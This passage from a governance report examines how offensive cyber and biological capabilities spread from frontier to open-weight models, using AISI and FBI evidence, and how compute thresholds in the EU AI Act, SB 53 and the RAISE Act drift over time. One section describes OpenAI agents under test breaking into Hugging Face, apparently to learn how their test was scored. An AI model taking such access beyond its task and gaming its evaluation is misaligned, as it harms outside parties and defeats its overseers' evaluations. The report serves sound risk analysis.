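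Even a 10% success rate could be useful to a criminal. If attempts are independent, 22 of them would give a 90% chance of at least one success. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas failed attempts against a real company might alert its security team. But a criminal who doesn't care which company they attack can spread the attempts across many targets.

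In April, AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks once it had access to them. Kimi K3 received almost the same judgment in the joint assessment. By May, AISI had reported this capability in only two closed models. By late summer, a less reliable form of it was available for download. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

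The best closed models were still well ahead. They had finished The Last Ones in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and reached step 28.5 on average. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CAISI found that the best models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

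The ability to complete another set of long attack scenarios has also spread from closed to open models. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security testing company Irregular, reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on these scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed frontier models began solving some in early 2026, and the open model Kimi K3 has now solved some too.

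### A target that only the newest models could break

Once several models could finish The Last Ones, AISI built a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both of these OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, had broken in on every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* lists 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

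The agents had to find their own methods, so they formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run, and 42.6 hours and $429 for a GPT-6 Astra run. Neither price would deter a serious attacker, so access to the models was the main barrier.

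The test was easier than AISI had intended because a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside, although they still had no login credentials. The network's machines had automated protection, but no security team was watching, and AISI had switched off one set of Windows defences for technical reasons. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test's flaws matter less for comparing the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same unintended help and still failed.

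Together, the two tests suggest that in late 2026 anyone could download a model with some chance of taking over a weak network, while hardened networks were at risk mainly from the newest closed models. Open-weight models may soon threaten hardened networks too. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* says AISI expects that they may have comparable abilities in 2027. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so AISI's earlier estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag would put the arrival of comparable open-weight models between January and April 2027, if their developers can match so large a jump at their usual speed.

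### What attackers have used so far

Beyond simulations of what a model can do, police reports give some idea of what criminals choose. The best evidence so far concerns Artex, a free program that lets a language model plan and carry out attacks with little human help. Its developer published it in the summer of 2026 and later withdrew it, saying that others had abused it, but copies still circulate. According to an FBI alert issued in November, attackers had used Artex against banks, governments, hospitals and other organisations, and some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

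Artex works with almost any model, including Claude and GPT, but the FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). The FBI explained that these models are capable enough and fairly cheap, and that they do not visibly resist requests presented as security testing.

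This is evidence of harm from capability that has spread, but it doesn't show that frontier models would do less damage if the same attackers used them. Attackers may have avoided frontier models because their developers refuse such requests and close accounts. The FBI could also examine only the attackers it had found, who may be less careful or less skilled than the rest. Not every disruption that autumn should count as evidence, either. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) reports that an FBI official saw no apparent link between Artex and several other outages and security problems in the news at the time.

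Artex also shows that an old model can become more dangerous without its parameters changing. A test on release day measures the model with the tools available then. If someone later publishes a better program for running it, everyone who has the weights can use the improvement, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. AISI's lag compares models under similar conditions, so it does not capture such later gains.

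Some attackers steal access to closed models. Greig describes an Amazon investigation into groups that used Artex to steal the credentials customers use to access AI models. The groups then used the stolen accounts to pay for the computing they needed to search for more. Criminals can therefore use a closed model before another developer has matched it, although the model's developer can cancel a stolen account once it notices the theft.

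### A trial with 153 novices

An absolute level of capability could matter most in biology, because one success might be enough to start an epidemic. Biological capability is also much harder to test than the ability to carry out cyberattacks. A simulated network shows whether a model can complete an attack, but checking a model's advice about a virus doesn't show whether someone could follow it successfully in a laboratory.

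Hong and colleagues tested that step directly in a randomized trial published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted biology laboratory tasks, either with AI models available in mid-2025 or with ordinary internet resources. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. If the groups were nearly equal in size, those percentages correspond to four people with AI and five without it.

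The trial had so few successes that it can rule out only a very large effect. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates is about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI help might have made success much less likely or nearly three times as likely. The result is hard to reconcile with a model that lets, say, a quarter of novices succeed. But a trial would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this trial had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

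Even a precise null result would apply only to novices. Someone with a biology degree might gain much more from the same model if they already have the practical skills the participants lacked and need help only with a few difficult decisions. They might also gain less, because they already know most of what the model could tell them.

The models in the trial were near the frontier in mid-2025, and open-weight models have since passed that general level. The trial is therefore better evidence about capability that has already spread than about the newest models, which could affect novices quite differently. It suggests that downloading a model of that standard does not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but this is limited reassurance about a harm that needs only one success among a great many people.

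### Harm during a developer's own tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing open-weight models. No criminal or careless customer was behind the attack. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. The attack's apparent main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

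Keeping a model's parameters secret or restricting its customers would not have prevented this harm, because it came from the developer's own use. So a model can be dangerous while only its developer has it, before anyone outside has examined it.

The incident is weaker evidence about how often such things will happen. It was a single case, and OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, so we can infer little from it about agents doing office work. The model also may not have needed to be the newest in the world. The incident required capable agents, a lot of computing power and inadequate isolation. Frontier developers had these first, but followers will have them later, possibly with smaller safety teams.

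The risk from new systems fades only so far with age. A developer may learn to contain its own model, but a rival that trains an equally capable one has built a different system, whose behaviour is unknown. Pilz and colleagues consider the extreme case of a model that nobody can control. Even if the leading developer recognises the danger and never deploys it, cheaper training keeps increasing the number of others who could build something similar. The danger would then depend on an absolute level of capability. If the leader slows down to work on safety, its followers also get closer, which leaves less time to find a solution before they reach the same level.

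### How far a head start helps defenders

The best argument for worrying less about capability that has spread is that defenders can have more capable models than attackers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their most advanced models to find and fix security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even in a field where models have stopped improving, these developers could run many more copies than an attacker can. Defenders could then use the time before a capability spreads to prepare, as AISI also argues.

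Whether this works depends on the balance between offence and defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how that balance changes when both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, extra investment first favours the attacker and later the defender. A simple calculation shows why this can happen with software. If a program has n flaws, an attacker finds each with probability a, and the defender has already fixed each with probability b, the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

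1 − (1 − a(1 − b))ⁿ

For a program with ten flaws, the results are as follows.

| Share of flaws the attacker finds | Share already fixed | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 99% | 99% | 9% |
| 50% | 90% | 40% |
| 50% | 45% | 96% |

*Illustrative figures, assuming that the searches are independent.*

In the top three rows, both sides have equally good tools. Moderately good tools help the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, while excellent tools leave almost no flaws to find. In the fourth row, the defender has a head start, which cuts the chance from 94% to 40%. In the last row, the defender's model still finds 90% of the flaws, but users install only half of the fixes, so the head start gives no benefit.

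Slow patching is a serious problem in practice. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and take offline any old systems they cannot patch or monitor. A large software company may manage that, but a small hospital with old equipment often can't, so an attacker with a two-year-old model could still have an advantage over it. For such targets, hacking is like the harms that require only an absolute level of capability.

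Defenders also need access to capable models. When Hugging Face investigated its breach, safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests for help, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In that case, the capability that had spread was more useful to the victim than the frontier models were. Z.ai also argues that releasing its models helps defenders. By its own count, the models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high-severity or critical, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But anyone with the weights can use the same ability to attack. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, but acknowledged that it would have no control over how they were used afterwards.

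Pilz and colleagues point out that the head start is largest against individuals and smallest against states or rich companies that train their own models. They also doubt that leading developers will build defensive tools without being paid to. Some of these tools would need intrusive powers. A tool that automatically protects a power grid might need access to sensitive systems, and one that protects people against manipulation might need to read their private messages.

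In biology, a better model may not help defenders enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein predictor that cannot easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Even if it could, a lag of several months would leave little time to test, manufacture and distribute a treatment. Defences that don't depend on having the better model look more promising. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and governments can control some laboratory equipment. Both would work whichever model an attacker used, as long as the attacker still needed the DNA or equipment.

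### Small models that were never near the frontier

The case for using a head start assumes that a leading developer encounters each danger first, which may not hold for small specialised models. Heim and Pilz mention models that predict how viral proteins interact with their hosts. Such models could help someone develop a biological weapon, and they don't need much training compute. Training AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP, which would now cost about $200 at the earlier rough rate of $1 million for 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

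A university laboratory with no reason to test for misuse might produce a dangerous model of this kind. The capability would not be limited to a few companies at first, and we would have no reason to expect tests of the best chatbots to warn us of it. The falling cost of compute would hardly matter, because the model would be affordable from the start.

Pilz and colleagues accept the objection but expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. That seems reasonable for hacking and manipulation, which draw on many skills at once. It is less convincing for biological design, where a narrow model can be the best tool available. Such a model still requires suitable data, a user who knows what to ask it, and laboratory work to produce what it designs. General-purpose models could gradually supply some of that expertise, so a specialised model that only experts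 can use today might become more dangerous as better assistants spread, even if nobody improved it.

Targeted training can narrow the gap for large models as well. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws in controlled environments, and reports that it beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. It trailed them on ExploitBench and was still months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's broader cyber index. A developer can therefore appear to match the leaders on one dangerous skill while remaining well behind on others, and an average lag would not show this difference.

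## How legal thresholds change in effect as costs move

Most laws on advanced AI use training compute to decide which models they cover, because dangerous capability is hard to define in a statute and impossible to test before a model exists. A compute threshold is a fixed number of operations, but the cost of performing those operations and the capability a developer can get from them change every year. The law's reach therefore changes even without an amendment.

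### What the laws measure

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a copy of the provision current to 27 July 2026, gives two ways for a model to enter this category. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The second is for the Commission, the EU's executive, to designate the model as having equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

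Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The July 2026 amendments delayed other parts of the Act but not the rules for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

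California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting compute from any later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

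New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 identified large developers by their compute spending. Later amendments replaced that test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue.

An October 2023 US executive order had already used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, requiring developers to report their largest training runs to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

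| Law | Status | Compute trigger | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP | Capabilities, or designation by the Commission |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million |
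| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Size of a computing cluster |

The EU has the most flexible process for changing its threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The revoked order had left revisions to the Secretary of Commerce.

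The Commission has not yet used this flexibility to change the threshold. In 2025, it planned to brief governments on an update, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. By April 2026, experts and EU governments were urging an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), which calls the threshold outdated. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late July.

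### A fixed number for a moving target

The EU threshold is a proxy for a level of capability that can change. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding but explain how the Commission will apply the Act, state that this level is not fixed and is expected to change over time.

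The category therefore mainly covers the newest models. A model that only matches GPT-4 in 2026 does not have high-impact capabilities in the Act's sense, however dangerous GPT-4's level of capability might be if misused. The Commission could try to designate the model, but it would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An annex to the Act lets the Commission consider how many people use a model, and presumes a large effect on the market once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. User counts are less helpful for an open-weight model than for a popular online service, because people can download the model without registering.

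Because the definition moves, a developer whose model will cross the threshold can also try to avoid the legal duties by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced, using benchmark results or forecasts. It can make this argument when it notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. That may be before training starts, since companies plan their compute in advance. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Planned safeguards are not a valid argument, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is no risk.

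The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A model trained with more compute than this normally counts as a general-purpose model if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its developer has lighter duties on documentation and copyright. The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP as the typical training compute for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. Under the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, such a model would be trained on about 17 trillion tokens.

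Specialised models can fall outside both categories. In one example from the guidelines, a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can do little else. The same reasoning would exclude a model that only designs proteins. The revoked American order had a separate threshold for biological models, but AlphaFold's training compute was well below it.

### More models cross the line as frontier runs grow

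Training GPT-4 took about twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, and training Grok 4 took about 50 times the threshold two years later. As the largest training runs grow further past a fixed threshold, less ambitious developers start to cross it too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) found four models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2023 and cites a count of about 30 by April 2025. The number of models above 10²³ FLOP had grown in the same way a few years earlier. According to Epoch AI, only two models exceeded that level in 2020, while developers released over 40 in 2023 alone.

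Two forecasts extend the trend. Kumar and Manning start from the industry's total AI compute, which they expect to grow 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide that training compute between large and small models as developers did from 2017 to 2023, when models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run typically took about 90% of the total training compute.

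Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts its projection from the largest training run instead. In its median scenario, that run's compute grows 4.6-fold a year, which leads to a $200 billion training cluster by 2030. The number of notable models released each year grows by 18% annually, and their sizes relative to the largest run follow the same pattern they have since 2010.

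| Models released by | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | About 30 |
| End of 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | – |
| End of 2029 | – | – | 235 |

*Cumulative medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. Epoch AI's dates are the start of the following year.*

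In Epoch AI's less likely scenarios, the number of models that pass 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 ranges from 61 to 528. It is 61 if investment stalls at $30 billion for the largest cluster and only one or two companies keep spending at that level, and 528 if investment reaches $1 trillion and spreads across many developers. These scenarios are judgements about plausible extremes, not the ends of a confidence interval. For each scenario, Epoch AI calculates a separate 80% interval for its uncertainty about hardware, the length of training runs and the spread of model sizes.

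Both methods did reasonably well on past data. Kumar and Manning's method gives 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, compared with an actual count of 24, but they had based the size of that year's largest run on the data. Epoch AI used data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024, and was off by an average of five models across four thresholds.

In April 2025, about 30 models were known to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and two to exceed 10²⁶. The leading developers have since disclosed too little for a reliable count, so nobody can properly check the forecasts against the number of models today. Epoch AI looks for large models from lesser-known developers partly by searching for benchmark scores as high as those of models known to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Such scores become weaker evidence every year, because software progress lets models reach them with less compute. Bertuzzi expected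 tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months of April 2026, which is consistent with Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 32 new ones in 2026.

The forecasts also include models that developers may never offer in Europe, and they leave out many smaller models because they cover only notable ones. They therefore don't show how many models regulators will have to deal with. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built the second from the first. This matches the Commission's guidelines, under which all later development by the same company belongs to the original model.

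### Old capabilities drop below it as training gets more efficient

Software progress has the opposite effect. Suppose a capability that worries lawmakers takes exactly 10²⁵ FLOP when it first appears. If the compute needed falls by a factor of s each year, then after t years a developer needs

10²⁵ ÷ s^t

With the low, central and high rates from the earlier statistical estimates, the results are as follows.

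| Software factor per year | After one year | After two years | After three years | Falls below 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | After 4.2 years |
| 10 | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 10²² | After 2 years |
| 20 | 5 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²¹ | After 1.5 years |

At the rough rental rate used earlier, $1 million for 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $20 million, in line with the European Commission's estimate of tens of millions. After three years, a model with the same capability would cost about $740,000 at the low rate of software progress and $20,000 at the central one, even if chips got no cheaper. At the central rate, training it would also take less compute than the lower EU threshold. The faster rates may not last for three years, so the right side of the table is much less certain than the left.

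This has already happened with DeepSeek-V3, at roughly the low rate. DeepSeek reported training the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each one, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a sixth of GPT-4's compute and a third of the EU threshold, yet DeepSeek-V3 generally scored higher than the original GPT-4, which was released 21 months earlier.

California's higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, excludes more models. If a capability first appeared in a run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, reproducing it would take less than 10²⁶ FLOP after about 18 months if software improved threefold a year, or after about eight months if it improved tenfold. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 fell below the threshold from the start, because they used less than about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute.

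The two problems call for opposite corrections. Raising a threshold keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but more models with the original capability then fall below it. If the threshold were lowered to follow that capability, it would cover a rapidly growing number of models, most of them harmless. Article 51 is unclear about which correction to make. Its reference to algorithmic improvements could justify a lower number, since less compute now achieves more, while its aim of reflecting "the state of the art" supports a higher one. The Commission reads high-impact capabilities as a moving level, which favours raising the threshold.

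### Thresholds tied to the largest run

A threshold can also move automatically. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, so the threshold rises as developers train larger models. Kumar and Manning describe a version for regulators. At the start of each quarter, the regulator would note the largest model so far, and the rules would apply to any model trained that quarter with at least a tenth of that model's compute.

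They forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals that range from 6 to 35. A stricter rule, covering only models with about a third of the largest run's compute, would cover 6 to 8. A regulator could plan its staffing around numbers like these, but they depend on how concentrated the industry remains. In Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030, the number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute ranges from 3 to 56 a year.

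The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest training run, which is not public for the closed models of 2026. The EU can find this out more easily than an outside researcher can, because developers that notify the Commission must report their estimated compute to two significant figures.

The compute needed for an older capability falls much further below a relative threshold, which rises with the largest training run, than below a fixed one. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a relative threshold that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP reaches 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP after three years. At the low rate of software progress, a capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP then needs 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 3,400 times below the relative threshold, compared with 27 times below a fixed one. At the central rate, it is 125,000 times below the relative threshold. With Grok 4 as the largest known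 run, a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run would already exempt a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4. Kumar and Manning accept that whether this matters depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier.

### A developer with little revenue

Suppose a start-up with large investors and little income trains an open-weight model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $400 million at the same rental rate. The EU rules apply in full if the company offers the model in Europe, because the Act has no revenue test and treats free distribution in the course of a commercial activity as placing a model on the market. The Act excuses some open-source developers from documentation duties, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

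Under California's law, the start-up would have to publish a report on the model and disclose safety incidents, but it would not need a plan for catastrophic risks. The revenue test ignores money from investors, even though investors paid for the run, so a company could be worth tens of billions of dollars and still count as small. The test does include the revenue of affiliates, so a subsidiary of Amazon or Google would not count as small. Because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a fast-growing developer can also keep counting as small for months after its revenue passes $500 million.

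If the start-up used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead, California's law would not apply to it at all, while the EU presumption still would.

### Distilled and modified models

Distillation is harder for a compute threshold to deal with, because someone else used most of the compute behind the model to train the teacher. A recital in the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in a model's cumulative compute, but generating the data takes very little. If a teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token, producing 100 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2% of the threshold. The recital does not mention the far larger amount of compute used to train the teacher.

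Who trains the student also matters in the EU. The guidelines treat everything a company develops from its own large pre-training run as the same model, and list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell one model from another. A small model that a frontier developer distils from its flagship would therefore probably have the same legal status as the flagship. An equally capable student that a rival trained on answers bought through an API would more naturally count as a new model, with training compute far below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

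Dollar thresholds also change in effect, because cheaper hardware can bring the same training run below them. SB 53 does not mention distillation, but the June 2025 version of New York's act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. A student that used 3% of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP teacher would cost about $6 million at the earlier rental rate, so the act would have covered it. A year later, with chips improving at the rate Epoch AI has measured, the same run would cost about $4 million and would not be covered.

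Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. A company that exceeds the threshold for a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties that come with that status, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

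A third of GPT-4's compute is 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $14 million at the earlier rate. Removing an open-weight model's refusals takes only a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it would not become a provider. The one-third limit also rises with the original model's compute. As the rule is written, a company could use 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the systemic-risk threshold, to modify a model as large as Grok 4 and still not count as its provider. California includes later fine-tuning in a model's total but has no equivalent of the one-third rule, so it is less clear when a company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes a frontier developer itself.

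### A budget split across several runs

These laws apply their compute thresholds to each model separately. If a company divides $1 billion equally between ten models, each gets about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below California's. If it trains a hundred models for $10 million each, every model is below both thresholds. Splitting one model's training into stages would not avoid the EU threshold, because pre-training and everything the company does to the model afterwards count together. California's definition also adds later fine-tuning to the original run.

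A company might split its budget between experiments and final training runs for ordinary reasons. Frontier developers already use most of their research compute outside the final runs of released models. The EU guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run, after any smaller experiments. A developer could therefore spend billions of dollars finding a better method and then apply it in a run below the threshold.

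The cost test in New York's first version would not have changed this. It counted a developer's total spending on frontier models, but a model qualified as one only if its final run used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $200 million at the earlier rental rate. If chips keep improving at the measured 49% a year, the cost of that run will fall below $100 million in about 21 months. The cost condition would then exempt some runs that still met the compute condition.

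## Whether rules should follow the developer or the capability

A government can avoid many of the problems with compute thresholds by regulating companies instead of models. But a rule for the largest companies no longer covers every company with a capability once smaller companies have it, so some people want rules that apply to the capability itself. Others doubt that either kind of rule can contain dangerous capabilities for long. They disagree about whether governments should prepare for these capabilities to spread or stop anyone from training the most dangerous models.

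### Rules for the largest developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, argues for regulating companies. Its sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though the figure is only an illustration.

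They count five to ten American firms that build frontier systems, so a regulator with few technical experts could give each one proper attention and leave start-ups alone. Caputo (2025) makes a similar case for rules based on large-scale computing, which fall on the companies best able to bear them, but warns that such rules depend on pre-training continuing to drive progress. A spending test depends on this less because it also counts post-training, experiments and staff. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the usual American threshold. A spending test would cover it because OpenAI spends enough to qualify.

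Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or an insider might sabotage its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with it. Testing each model alone could miss what they can do together. A company-wide rule can also cover models that the developer uses but never sells. This matters because internal use can cause harm outside the company, as when OpenAI's own tests led to the attack on Hugging Face.

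Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. A drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve drugs one at a time. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. AI developers keep retraining their models and connecting them to new tools, and it is hard to say when an altered model counts as a new one. A company-based rule need not settle that question, because the developer could report at fixed intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found, and again before any decision likely to add a lot of capability.

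After choosing which companies to cover, regulators must still decide how strict the rules should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options that range from public disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses a self-regulatory organisation that the US government is considering, whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body, or that the body's rules would stifle the industry.

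A company might try to escape a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected firms as one. Followers are a bigger problem. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to June 2025, which suggests its total spending was well below $1 billion. A year later it released probably the most capable open-weight model then available. If its spending tripled each year, as OpenAI's compute bill has, Z.ai would have reached the trigger in 2026. But other followers will still be below it, and American law has limited power over Chinese companies.

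Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They still consider it necessary because the newest systems would pose risks of their own, but they admit they have no very good answer to the risks from systems behind the frontier.

### Rules that follow a capability

If a model's ability to help with a cyberattack is dangerous when only the leading developer has it, it is still dangerous a year later when others have it too, unless defences have improved. Companies apply this reasoning in their safety frameworks by setting capability thresholds. They state in advance what they will do if their models become able to cause certain kinds of severe harm.

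*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts these thresholds to models that anyone can download. Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. In areas that include hacking and biological threats, it sets red lines for outcomes a developer must not accept and yellow lines for warning signs that call for stronger safeguards. To judge the risk, a developer considers what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society could withstand the harm.

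The same test result can therefore lead to different decisions. Tse and colleagues want open models to trigger safeguards at a lower level of capability, because a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over their use. Better defences could also make it acceptable to publish a model that would be too dangerous to publish now. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of openness, in which a developer could share a more capable model only after showing that this was safe.

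These commitments are voluntary, and a company can weaken them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. ARI is an American advocacy group that wants a binding federal law, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

Legal capability thresholds would require testing every model that might cross them. At the central rate of software progress, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP in two years, and in 2025 researchers knew of more than ten times as many models above 10²³ FLOP as above 10²⁵. Users can also make any number of new versions by retraining an open model. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, point out that rules based on an absolute level of capability might someday apply to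 individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers might avoid looking for a dangerous capability if finding it brought new legal duties. A law could remove that incentive by requiring tests regardless of what the developer expects to find. But it would then need a simpler criterion for who must run them, such as a company's spending, a model's training compute or the decision to release it. One option is a short automated test before any public release, followed by a full examination of the models that score highly. This would keep the work manageable, though it would miss models that developers keep private.

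### Using the head start to prepare

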